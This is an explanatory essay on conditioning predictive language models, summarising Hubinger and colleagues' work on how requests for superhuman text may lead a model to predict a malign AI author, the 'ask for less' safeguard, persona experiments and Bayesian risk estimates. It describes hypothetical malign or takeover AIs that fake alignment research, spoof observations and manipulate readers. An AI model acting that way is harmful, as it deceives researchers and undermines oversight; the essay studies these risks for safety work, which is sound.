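# Asking predictive models only for what humans could plausibly write

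## How can a model that predicts text end up predicting an AI author?

A large language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting it until its estimates fit what people wrote. The trained model can draft essays, computer code and research summaries, and some AI safety researchers want to use it for harder work, including research on how to make AI safe. One precaution is to ask the model only for text that a human could plausibly have written. If a request calls for text better than any human could write, the model may predict that the author is an advanced AI system, which may be hostile to the people who read the result.

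*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the main account of this danger. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, is a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He and his co-authors asked what people could safely do with a very capable language model when they can't yet reliably find out what it internally represents as true.

### Working back from a text to its source

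Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a *predictive model*, a system that outputs its estimate of what it would observe next, given what it has observed so far. Every document has a history that the document mostly leaves out. Someone with particular training and motives wrote it at a particular time for particular readers, and a program later collected it from a website. All of these facts affect which word is likely to come next. For example, a page that opens with botanical Latin is more likely to go on to discuss stamens than football, because its author is more likely to be a botanist. A good predictor therefore infers the hidden facts that would best explain the text so far, then uses them to predict how it continues.

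*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows, what David wants and what kind of story the author is telling. Hubinger and colleagues hold that a capable model must also represent much of the world around an author, since what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. They expect it to represent things close to the author in more detail than things far away. That world includes other AI systems and the text they produce.

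A model draws these inferences from a *conditional*, which is usually a prompt, though fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can have a similar effect. A conditional about one moment can change what the model infers about an earlier one. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the news that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was already in the ground yesterday. The inference also depends on the information the model already has. Given the news that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model trained on the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there had been an earthquake. The model may therefore infer a different explanation from the one the operator had in mind when choosing the conditional.

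An operator can impose only an *observation conditional*, which fixes what a reader would see, such as a byline, but leaves open the fact behind it, such as who really wrote the piece. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an illustration from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a camera films a diamond in a vault. A thief who takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera can leave the footage looking just as it would if the diamond were still there. A system that predicts footage can therefore start from "the camera shows a diamond" but not from "the diamond is there". For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which events in the world become text on the internet and then training data. Developers could tighten the conditional by training on text labelled with its date and web address, but a label is also an observation, and somebody could have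 forged it.

A small demonstration in the 2023 paper shows both the usefulness of such conditionals and their limits. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, was given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. The model continued with an essay explaining that no single solution exists, which is probably what a human article under that heading would have contained. When the words "ARC Technical Report" were added to the heading, after the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, the continuation announced that it presented a full solution. The new heading had shifted the prediction towards a more ambitious kind of document. The demonstration could not show whether the model was now making its best attempt at the problem or only imitating a report that claims success.

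This reasoning assumes that the language model is a predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues present that as an assumption. Their paper lists other possibilities, including that the model is a loose bundle of rules of thumb or an agent that seeks power while passing for a predictor. They write that if people know only that a system was trained to predict, they can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way in unfamiliar situations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged that training on prediction alone had kept producing predictors rather than agents even as models grew much larger. He cut his estimate of the chance that such training alone would cause a catastrophic problem from 5–10% to 1–5%. This is one researcher's interpretation of the evidence, and he had argued for the same view beforehand.

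The predictive picture is more contested for today's models, because companies train them much further after the prediction stage. Marks and colleagues consider the view that this later training merely conditions the underlying predictor, and find it "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. They leave open how much of a trained assistant's behaviour the predictive picture explains. Hubinger expects that if the predictive picture fails, it will be because of heavy reward-based training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, since such training favours systems with lasting goals of their own.

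### Strong chess and solved research problems

Suppose a predictive model receives the record of an exceptionally strong chess game and has to infer who played it. Hubinger and colleagues compare 1990, when the most likely explanation was a pair of brilliant human players, with 2022, by which time a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly the work of a computer. Even if the moves were identical, a well-informed observer should draw a different conclusion at each date, because the population of players who might have made them had changed.

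Two trends make a model more likely to infer that a text has an AI author. As AI systems write more of the internet, any given page is more likely to be machine-written, whatever its quality. And as AI systems improve, high quality itself becomes a sign of an AI author. This happened in chess, though an ordinary club game still looked like human play in 2022. An operator can do little about the volume of machine-written text, but can choose how good an answer to ask for.

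The authors give a modest example from GPT-3.5. They had it write a short, bland essay on the future of AI, then prompted it to complete a sentence naming the author. When the prompt came after the essay, the model wrote "an AI writer". When the same prompt came before the essay, it wrote "Sophia". One possible explanation is that the model's own prose served as evidence that an AI had written the essay. But the authors point out that articles may end with such a line mainly when an AI wrote them, that fine-tuning may have inclined this model to describe itself as an AI, and that the outputs had changed when they reran their prompts later. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it.

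The same inference applies if an operator conditions on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing one year from now. Such a document could be a joke or a piece of fiction, or its author could be overclaiming. To make these explanations less likely, the operator can add further observations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest detailed technical analysis from other sources, coverage in reliable newspapers, and signed testimonials from researchers who have checked the work. The more likely explanation is then that somebody produced an extraordinary piece of work, or something that fooled every expert who looked at it. Human researchers might have done this in a year, though at the current rate of progress that is very improbable. An AI system far more capable than any human might also have done it. Whether the model predicts a human or an AI author depends on the relative probability of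 these two explanations.

Chess computers had left plenty of games behind by 2022, but no AI system has left a solution to alignment in anyone's training data. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need such examples. It only has to assign some probability, however small, to a superintelligent AI existing now or soon, and a request that humans are unlikely to satisfy then raises that probability. They conclude that models would start to predict hostile superintelligences before any had been built. The argument seems right about the direction of the effect wherever an AI would be more likely than a human to produce the requested text. It doesn't establish the size of the effect, since a tiny probability can rise a long way and still be tiny.

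Restricting the request to the present day does not clearly help. Fewer powerful AI systems exist now than are likely to exist later, which makes a human author more likely. But humans are even less likely to find a complete solution this week than after years of work, so the restriction also counts against a human author.

### Why an imitation of a hostile AI is dangerous

Predicting an AI author can be harmless. For example, a model that predicts a chess computer's next move gives its user a good move. But the prediction can be harmful if the author is a *malign AI*, an AI system whose aims conflict with its readers' aims and which may write to manipulate them. If the most likely author of a miraculous alignment paper is a malign AI, an accurate prediction of that paper would be manipulative text. A researcher who trusted it might build an AI system that an adversary designed.

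*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a related post written under Hubinger's mentorship, gives a deliberately cartoonish story about why a future AI might produce fake alignment research. In the story, an AI has secretly taken over its world and controls whole galaxies. It reasons that people in other worlds, where it does not exist, may be using predictive models to simulate a history with a thousand years of excellent alignment research, and that they will copy out whatever they find. So it uses a tiny fraction of its resources to have its humans produce a thousand years of fake research, which gets its own code into worlds it could not otherwise reach. It might also do this because it suspects that it is in a simulation itself.

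The scenario requires a very patient AI with an unusual interest in other worlds, and a reader may well find that far-fetched. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a complete solution to alignment within a year is also far-fetched, so a model that has to explain one will be choosing among strange explanations. They add that only some of the possible hostile AIs would need to care about deceiving the users of predictive models. A simpler motive would also be enough. An AI that wanted people in its own time to adopt a flawed design would have good reason to publish a persuasive paper in its favour, and a model that predicted the paper would pass the flaw on to readers in the present.

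A more practical objection is that a language model of roughly human skill cannot work out what a superintelligence would write, any more than a club player can reproduce the moves of the best chess computer. Its prediction should therefore be a clumsy imitation that lacks the superhuman cunning. Hubinger and colleagues agree that such a model would not get the superintelligence's output exactly right, but they compare it to a human alignment researcher who is doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should take that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human. They suggest that hundreds of such people working could threaten humanity's survival.

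The analogy shows that a text's purpose is separate from how cleverly its author pursues it. A weak predictor loses much of the cleverness but keeps the purpose, and an adversary of ordinary human ability can do real damage in work that is hard to check, such as alignment research. The analogy does not show that a weak model is as dangerous as the AI it imitates. Yet for most of their paper, Hubinger and colleagues assume that reading a model's prediction of a malign superintelligence is always fatal. That assumption is defensible as a rule for designing precautions, but the analogy does not support it as a description of what a clumsy imitation would do to a careful reader.

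Hubinger writes in a 2025 essay that even a very limited model can try to output what it expects a superintelligent AI to say, but it will be very bad at it. He adds that as the model gets better at prediction, training increasingly favours characters based on its guess about real superintelligences over characters taken from fiction about AI. On this account, the objection is fair for weak models but applies less as models improve.

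### Safe only where safety was already likely

If some outputs will be imitations of a hostile AI, checking them could work for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that checking works more widely, because almost nothing people want from a powerful AI comes in a form that anyone knows how to verify, and because a checking system may have weaknesses of its own.

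Without a dependable check, the safety of the output depends on which world the model predicts. Suppose an operator asks for alignment research from some future decade. If hostile AI systems are unlikely to exist by then, an accurate model will mostly predict human researchers, and people can read the output safely. If hostile systems are likely to exist by then, an accurate model will predict a world that contains them, and they may have written the research. The prediction is therefore safe only in futures that were going to turn out well anyway. The paper concludes that the method, used without precautions, does nothing to reduce the overall probability of catastrophe. Greater accuracy doesn't help, because a more accurate model follows the real future more closely, including whatever is wrong with it.

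The argument is strongest when the operator asks about the distant future and leaves the model to fill in everything between. A world heading for disaster still has some years of ordinary human work ahead of it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* uses this fact, arguing that a thousand years of simulated history would probably include the arrival of a misaligned AI, while ten years might not. The post also assumes that no manipulative AI is at work in our own world, because if one were, the operator's choices would no longer matter. But a shorter span gives the imagined researchers less time, so a spectacular result is less likely to be their work and more likely to come from a hidden AI. To benefit from the safe years, the operator has to ask for something that people could have achieved in them.

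Hubinger and colleagues regard it as highly unsafe to ask a predictive model to predict itself or another AI system, including through the common practice of having a model continue a dialogue from the label "AI:". The most promising use they can find is to have the model predict humans doing difficult work in a world without powerful AI systems, either an altered present or a possible future. They expect text from human authors, even very unusual ones, to be "fairly safe". Humans also deceive one another, so their text is only relatively safe, but readers have long experience with human deception and none with the superhuman kind.

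## What does the safeguard tell an operator to ask for?

The safeguard, which Hubinger and colleagues call "Ask for less", limits what an operator requests. In its strict form, a request is considered unsafe if it asks for anything better than a human would be likely to produce. An operator may have a language model draft the critiques, computer programs and experiment plans that working researchers write every week, but not a breakthrough that no researcher is likely to make, even if the model could produce one.

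The wider form of the rule extends the limit to the *max human level*, which is what the most capable group of people could achieve under ideal conditions in a reasonable time. Hubinger and colleagues give five years as an example. An operator could therefore ask for what twenty leading specialists could produce with generous funding and no other duties. The wider form depends on additional precautions, such as describing a world in which powerful AI systems are less likely to exist, so that a human team remains the most likely author of demanding work. Without such precautions, Hubinger and colleagues expect requests to become unsafe beyond what a median human would do. No precaution helps above the max human level, because no human society could have produced the text and it must therefore have some other author.

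A request can pass one of the two forms and fail the other. A competent review of a published argument passes both, since thousands of people could write one. A theory that would take a large team five years fails the strict form but may pass the wider one if the request also describes the team and the five years. If the operator asks for the same theory from one person by next week, the request fails both. The operator therefore has to choose the author's circumstances as carefully as the quality of the work.

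### Asking for more than the model can do

A model's own ability sets another limit. Hubinger and colleagues advise operators to stay on what they call the *capability elicitation frontier*, where requests draw out everything a model can do without asking for more.

Suppose a model can write a competent critique of a research paper but nothing better, and an operator asks it for the most brilliant refutation in the history of the field. The model will probably produce its competent critique, perhaps in a grander style. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that overreaching often works in this sense, because it gets the model's best work. But the operator gets work no better than a request for a competent critique would have produced, with a higher chance that the model is imitating a hostile AI. For this reason the paper advises against asking for a full solution to the alignment problem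 until a model can produce one.

Hubinger and colleagues resist staying far below the frontier, though it may seem safest, because they want to use predictive models to reduce the danger from AI in general. Following *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, they weigh the risk of asking for too much against the risk of doing too little, in which case a less careful developer may cause a catastrophe first. An operator who accepts that reasoning has grounds to use all of a model's safe ability. Someone who only wants help with a literature review can stay far below the frontier and lose only some usefulness.

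An operator can ask for more as models improve. Early models have no dangerous abilities, so an operator can safely ask them for anything. The authors hope that careful requests will remain safe for more capable models, up to the level of the most capable humans. Beyond that level, they know of no way to condition a model that safely draws out everything it can do. An operator should therefore ask for no more than the model can do or the most capable humans could do, whichever is lower.

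### Naming a person, an institution or a web address

An operator can make a human author more likely by naming a specific person. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that imitates a single researcher, using a conditional that implies the researcher is in a good mood and slept well the night before. They argue that researchers differ so much between their best and worst days that such a model could be much more productive than the person it imitates. They suggest using it for tasks such as brainstorming, designing experiments, criticising arguments and writing code.

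This proposal fits the safeguard well, because everybody has good days and a model needs no strange explanation for one. According to the paper, a long string of somebody's best days could be extremely helpful, but two hundred perfect days in a row would be strange in anyone's career, so it seems safer to request one day's work at a time. The name also has to belong to someone whose writing, or at least whose reputation, appears in the training data. Otherwise the model has little basis for inferring what that person would write.

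An institution's name can raise the expected standard without singling out an individual. With the words "ARC Technical Report" in the heading, GPT-3.5 wrote a report that announced a solution instead of an evasive essay. Hubinger and colleagues print their first attempt with each heading, so they did not pick out favourable results. They also set the model to choose its most probable next word every time, which removes most of the chance variation. But one attempt with each heading is weak evidence, and the ARC label did not seem to work on base davinci, an OpenAI model without fine-tuning. An earlier version of the example used a future date instead of the ARC name, but Hubinger and colleagues removed it when further tests left them unsure that the date had an effect.

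Even where the label worked, it produced only a claim to have solved the problem. The printed continuation introduces a comprehensive approach, with principles, strategies and a discussion of their implications, but stops before giving any of them. Many more documents contain a claim to have solved a famous problem than contain a solution, so a model can predict the claim without knowing a solution. An institution's name can only bring out knowledge that the model already has. GPT-3.5 had no solution, so by the authors' own rule they requested too much from this model with their heading.

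Tagging the training text with web addresses and dates would identify a source more reliably than a heading can. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an operator could then give the model the address of a particular research forum, whereas a prompt today can only mention the forum's name. This would help exclude parody, for example, because a spoof textbook posted on 1 April would carry a different tag from a real one.

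The tags would go at random points in each document, which gives them another use. At the end of any passage, the operator could open a new tag and let the model fill in the address and date, showing where the model predicts such a passage would come from. If the address belonged to a site known for machine-written articles, the operator would have a warning that the request had gone wrong.

For this to work, the paper proposes that developers commit to putting only genuine tags in the training data. An operator could still use an invented tag in a prompt, as long as that tag never appeared there. The paper lists as an open question whether tags from reliable sources would make a model more accurate.

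### Working down a list of requests

An operator doesn't know in advance where a model's frontier lies, but Hubinger and colleagues briefly outline a way to find it. The operator lists conditionals from most to least likely, measures how the model's performance changes down the list, and stops once it no longer improves.

They don't work through a case, but criticizing published arguments can serve as one. Suppose the operator collects twenty arguments, each with an error that experts have identified but that does not appear in the model's training data. The operator sends the model the first request on the list for all twenty, counts the errors the model finds, and then does the same with the next request. The scores in this table are invented.

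| Request | What a human author would need | Errors found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A critique of this published argument by researcher X | An ordinary working day | 9 |
| A critique by researcher X on an unusually good day | Rest and concentration | 12 |
| A critique by X and two other specialists after a month's work | Time and funding | 15 |
| A critique by the ten best people in the field after a year's work | A rare collaboration | 15 |
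| A full solution to the problem that the argument addresses | A historic breakthrough | Not tried |

The fourth request brings no improvement, so the operator goes back to the third, uses it from then on, and never sends the model the request for a full solution.

The procedure always goes slightly too far, because the operator learns that improvement has ended only by making a request that brings none. Small steps between requests keep the excess small. The results could also be misleading, since with only twenty arguments, a rise from 12 to 15 could easily be luck, and so could the lack of a rise after that. More arguments would resolve this, but would also require more outputs from the riskier requests.

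The choice of measure matters too. If critiques are scored by whether they find an error that experts have already identified, the score does not depend on how persuasive they are. A reader who graded each critique on how impressive it seemed might keep giving higher marks to more confident prose, and so continue down the list long after the substance had stopped improving.

The order of the list should follow the model's estimates of what is likely, because those determine which author it infers. Hubinger and colleagues note that the operator's estimates may differ. For instance, a model with a detailed understanding of international politics might assign a major war a far lower probability than the operator would. They think operators could avoid this problem for future events by eliciting the model's probabilities, but expect this to be harder for imagined versions of the present.

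The procedure has a more serious gap for very capable models. It stops when performance stops improving, and a model with superhuman ability could keep improving well past anything humans could write. So before starting, the operator should also mark the last request on the list that a human could plausibly satisfy, and stop there even if scores are still rising.

A *decision transformer* would let the operator choose a level of reward directly. It learns to predict the reward an output will receive before producing the output, so when the operator supplies a reward, the model writes something that would earn it. Hubinger and colleagues see this as an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly, because the operator can request exactly the level of reward that matches the model's ability.

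The same control makes it easy to ask for too much. Suppose reviewers have marked thousands of human-written critiques out of 100, and the best received 85. A request for a critique worth 80 describes very good human work, but a request for one worth 100 describes something nobody in the data has written, so the model has to infer what sort of author could have written it. For this reason, the paper considers decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when operators are careless. It also warns that training a model on scored outputs may differ too much from its original training to assume that the model remains a safe predictor.

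### Does naming an expert improve the output?

Some of these methods assume that a model does better work when the prompt specifies a better author. The closest evidence comes from experiments on expert personas, in which researchers tell a model to answer as an expert, such as a doctor or a mathematician.

Expert personas help little on questions with one right answer. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Depending on the model and the type of expert, a persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. In one of the best results, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks when the persona was a specialist chosen to suit each question. When the specialist's field was very narrow, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of the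 tasks and better on half as many. On average, each step up in the persona's specialisation added 0.8 percentage points to accuracy, and each step up in its education added 0.7.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) worked with six models and found that personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one of their examples, a model correctly worked out the probability that two dice add up to at least three, then got the same question wrong when prompted to act as a mathematics expert.

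Personas help more with open-ended writing. Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model marks out of ten. Expert personas raised marks in five of its eight categories, including by 0.60 in science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 in coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format that suited the marking model, not to new factual knowledge.

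Of these experiments, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the most recent models. The researchers took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role to a chatbot, and ran each task with and without the role on eight models. A language model then marked the answers against a checklist. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

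| Model | Change in depth of expert content | Change in following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | −24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

Some of the extra depth was useful. One task asked for code to predict and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model's answer described a generic forecasting method, but when the prompt included "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that the large volumes of fluid doctors normally give for sepsis can harm patients with brain injuries. The gains in depth remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for the answers' greater length, and human markers largely agreed with the automatic depth scores.

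It is less clear that roles made the answers more accurate, because the result depended on which company's model did the marking. Roles also led most of the models to include slightly more unsupported detail, mainly because the answers were longer. Of 321 such failures from one model, about a third were statistics with no source and a quarter were named people, organisations or similar details. Like the ARC heading, a role can make text read like an expert's without the knowledge behind it.

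Ji and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which personas had small and unpredictable effects on test accuracy. One is a 2025 report by Savir Basil and colleagues, *Playing pretend*, whose subtitle states that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. These null results have at least two possible explanations, which have very different consequences for the safeguard.

Companies train assistants to answer well by default, so a model may already give its best answer without any mention of an expert. In that case a null result is the plateau that the list of requests is meant to find, and the operator should use the plainer request. This doesn't weaken the safeguard, which names a human to keep the predicted author human. A null result could also mean that the named author has little effect on the model's prediction. That would be bad for the safeguard, because a byline that doesn't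 affect the prediction can't keep the predicted author human.

An operator can help separate these explanations by naming a weak author and checking whether the work gets worse. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did something similar with personas that ranged from "uneducated" to graduate level. For the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy tended to rise with the persona's education in 51% to 88% of the tasks. The smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship. So at least some large models respond to an author's supposed ability, even when an expert persona improves their accuracy little. This is encouraging for the safeguard, but the study gave generic roles to fine-tuned assistants, and a pure predictor might respond differently to a real researcher's byline. Nor can we tell from the accuracy scores whether a model was predicting a human expert or an AI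 system playing one.

A change in the score after adding a name is also weak evidence that the model has inferred a more skilful author. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models personas with details irrelevant to the task, such as a first name or a favourite colour, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. An operator who gets better work after adding a researcher's name should therefore try some arbitrary names as well before crediting the improvement to the researcher's skill.

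## How unlikely can a request be before an AI becomes the likelier author?

An operator who sends a model increasingly demanding requests needs to know at what point an AI becomes a more likely author of the requested text than a human, so that they can stop before it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows what determines that point.

### Comparing the two authors

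Suppose a prompt describes a report that solves a famous open problem and appears within a year. Before it receives the prompt, the model gives some probability to the existence of a malign AI that could write such a report. Dividing that probability by the probability that no such AI exists gives the *prior odds*. The prompt then changes the odds:

odds of AI to human author = prior odds × (chance that the AI would produce the report ÷ chance that humans would produce it)

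These chances are for producing any report that fits the description, because the exact wording of a long text is very improbable whoever writes it. If the AI and the humans are equally likely to produce such a report, the fraction equals one and the prompt is no evidence about the author. If the AI is a hundred times more likely to produce one, the odds that it is the author are multiplied by a hundred.

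*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* simplifies the formula by assuming that the AI would almost certainly produce whatever the operator asks for. A request that humans would meet one time in a thousand then multiplies the odds that the author is an AI by a thousand. The table applies this to an invented case in which the model gives such an AI a prior probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that humans would meet the request | Odds of AI to human author | Chance of an AI author |
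|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The 9% comes from counting cases in ten million hypothetical worlds that all fit the information available to the model. A thousand of them contain the AI, and the report appears in all of those. The rest have no such AI, and the report appears in one in a thousand of them, or about ten thousand. The AI is therefore the author in 1,000 of the roughly 11,000 worlds where the report appears.

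The AI becomes the likelier author once humans are less likely to meet the request than the AI was to exist in the first place. But an operator who expects a malign output to be disastrous would want to stop much earlier. To keep the risk at 1%, the operator has to ask for things that humans would do at least one time in a hundred, and to keep it at 0.1%, things they would do about one time in ten.

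*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* derives a more permissive limit on how unlikely a request can be by comparing it with the operator's alternative plan. The limit is the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that the alternative would succeed. With the invented prior, an alternative that has a 90% chance of success rules out requests below about 1 in 1,100. If the alternative has only a 10% chance, the limit drops to about 1 in 90,000, where the author is almost certainly an AI. A request at the limit does no better than the alternative, even if every human-authored answer guarantees success. According to the post, going anywhere near the limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

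All these probabilities have to be the model's own. If an operator believes that humans would meet a request one time in 100 but the model puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, the real risk is 50%, not the 1% the operator calculated. The model's prior matters just as much. If the model had put the prior probability of an AI author at 1 in 100, even a request that humans would meet one time in 100 would have carried a 50% risk.

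Hubinger and colleagues think the prior could be "quite high" by the time anyone builds a sufficiently powerful predictive model. Uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could be enough to raise it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists as an open question whether people could safely test what probability a model assigns to the existence of a manipulative AI. Without such a test, an operator can use the formula to compare the risks of different requests, but not to certify that a particular request is safe.

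### An AI that may already exist

An operator might try to lower the odds that an AI wrote the predicted text by describing a world where powerful AI is hard to build. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing power, a long slump in AI research, or a catastrophic solar flare. They also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to go on working for a long time.

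A description of the future can't exclude an AI that already exists when the period begins. Such an AI might be capable of *spoofing*, or arranging what people observe to match an operator's request. If the request describes ruined factories, for example, the AI could plant the news reports about them and then write the research itself. If it can spoof anything, no description can lower the probability of an AI author below the probability the model already assigns to such an AI. A request much more likely than that will probably yield human work. If the request is less likely, it will probably yield the AI's work.

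*Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 post preceding the longer paper, shows how adding evidence to a prompt can make an AI a more likely author. In its example, a prompt introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher. Alice might only be overconfident, so the prompt adds that she has solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, and that three computer proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. Hardly any human, overconfident or brilliant, would have such a record. But as the post acknowledges, an AI that had taken over the world could have manipulated the researchers and the proof checkers. Each confirmation therefore makes an honest mistake less likely and a spoofing AI more likely. The post suggests asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them independently, which would help with mathematics but not with work that nobody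 can check so exactly.

The same post also describes a far more cautious civilisation. In 2000, humanity bans research into more capable machine learning, strictly controls any chip with more than 10,000 transistors, and starts spending 2% of its income on alignment. This continues for two thousand years, until researchers publish a textbook with the solution. One commenter objected that the likeliest explanation for these observations might be that a deceptive AI took over a few years ago and is faking them so that people will simulate it. Someone replied by asking why that would be more likely than humans simply having done something odd, and pointed out that the model's expectations would come from its vast training data.

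Under Bayes' rule, this disagreement depends on how the probability that such an AI exists and would stage these particular events compares with the probability that humans would keep up the ban for two thousand years. The reply is right that strangeness alone doesn't favour the AI. But worldwide bans have no record of lasting for millennia, so a model that learned from human history could give the human explanation an extremely low probability. The commenter's worry is more convincing for this prompt than for one about, say, a two-year restriction on chip exports.

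Developers could lower the floor by training a model only on data from before some date and asking it only about the years between that date and the present. The relevant prior would then be the chance that a malign AI already existed by that date. If this reduced the prior in the invented case from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, a request that humans would meet one time in 10,000 would carry a 1% risk instead of 50%. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could make the model much less useful, because developers would give up recent training data and all questions about the future.

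A model trained on everything could instead receive questions about an altered past, but its training data would show that the altered events never happened. If a prompt described a nuclear war in 2020, the model might treat it as fiction or as evidence that an AI had tampered with the record.

### Can the AI guess what the operator will ask?

An AI can match a request with near certainty only if it can predict the request. Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the 2023 paper, made this point in a comment on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. If the AI has only one chance in ten of guessing the request, that figure replaces the near certainty in the formula. In the invented case, a request that humans would meet one time in 10,000 carries a risk of about 9% instead of 50%. If the AI is no more likely to guess the request than humans are to meet it, the request doesn't raise the chance that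 an AI is the author.

Jermyn suggested that operators could make guessing harder by choosing at random among several equally useful requests. For example, a thousand different weather patterns might each change an election in a way that leads to helpful policies, and the operator could pick any of them for the prompt.

James Lucassen, the post's lead author, replied with a calculation. Suppose that four events would be equally helpful, that no two of them can happen together, and that each has a natural probability of one in eight. The operator picks one at random. The AI has a one in four chance of guessing which, twice the natural probability, so the odds that an AI is responsible double. But the operator could instead have asked for any one of the four. That has a natural probability of one in two, and the AI could bring it about for certain, so the odds again double. Picking an event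 at random is therefore no better than making the less specific request.

Jermyn accepted this and concluded that operators should use the least specific condition that serves their purpose. Lucassen agreed, but his example was very simple, so he wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising.

His reply rules out one way to exploit the AI's ignorance, but the AI may still be ignorant. It is reasonable to assume that spoofing is nearly certain for a request such as a full solution to alignment, which any AI with an interest in deceiving people could anticipate. That assumption is much less reasonable for a critique of an obscure paper by a particular researcher in a particular week. Malign AIs that don't care about the users of predictive models should also count for little in the calculation. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, which says that the floor falls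 accordingly if spoofing is less than certain.

The AI's ability to guess also affects their claim that conditioning should always make a malign superintelligence more probable. That is plausible for the ambitious requests they have in mind, but it cannot hold for every possible observation. The probability a model assigns to such an AI before an observation is the average of the probabilities it would assign after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is, so if some observations raise the probability, others must lower it.

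An unlikely prompt is not necessarily evidence that an AI wrote it. Any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An AI with no reason to influence the tosses would leave that probability unchanged, so a prompt that records the sequence is no evidence for the AI. It would be evidence only if an AI had known which sequence the operator was going to write down and had fixed the tosses to match. A request with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can make any hypothesis at most a thousand times more probable. The AI hypothesis comes close to this limit in cases of spoofing. A similar limit applies to quantilizers, a proposed type of AI system that picks at random from the top fraction of a reference distribution.

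### Explanations that the two-way comparison leaves out

So far we have considered two explanations for the report, that a malign AI wrote it or that humans wrote it in the world as the operator knows it. A more harmless possibility is that humans wrote it in a world where research is further along. Hubinger and colleagues raise this in a footnote about requests for extraordinary work in the present. The model might infer from such a request that the whole field has advanced faster than it did in reality, and then predict what people in that field would write. This would limit how improbable the human explanation can become, and therefore how strange the prediction gets.

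The size of the effect depends on how much probability the model gives such worlds. Suppose, in the invented case, that humans in the familiar world would meet a request one time in 100,000, which gives a 91% risk. Suppose the model also gives a 1 in 1,000 probability to a world with a more advanced field, where humans would meet the request one time in ten. The human explanation becomes eleven times as likely, and the risk drops to about 48%.

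Developers could encourage this inference by removing training data that makes the request seem implausible, such as evidence of how little progress the field has made. Hubinger and colleagues mention this option but point out that the model might learn to predict the filtering instead of the world the filtered data depicts.

The model might also treat the text as a prompt. People write many improbable things in prompts for language models, and many of those prompts end up on the internet and in training data. For a bizarre enough request, "somebody is prompting a model" may be a far better explanation than either human genius or a hidden AI. The model might then continue with what a person would add to a longer prompt, which would be useless but not hostile. Hubinger and colleagues expect companies to deal with this problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends prompts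 is of little use. They would prefer a model that identifies the text as a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the described events were real. That would restore the operator's control, but the model would again have to weigh a human author against a malign AI. Another possible and much more mundane explanation is that a person wrote the text with ordinary AI help.

When the model gives these alternatives significant probability, the percentages in the table are too high. The trade-off remains, though, because any explanation involving only humans becomes less likely as the operator asks for more.

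### Many requests

A research programme would need many outputs. If each output independently has a 1% chance of coming from an AI author, the chance that at least one of a hundred outputs comes from an AI author is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Hubinger and colleagues give the general rule that an operator can expect one such output after roughly 1/*p* runs, where *p* is the risk per run.

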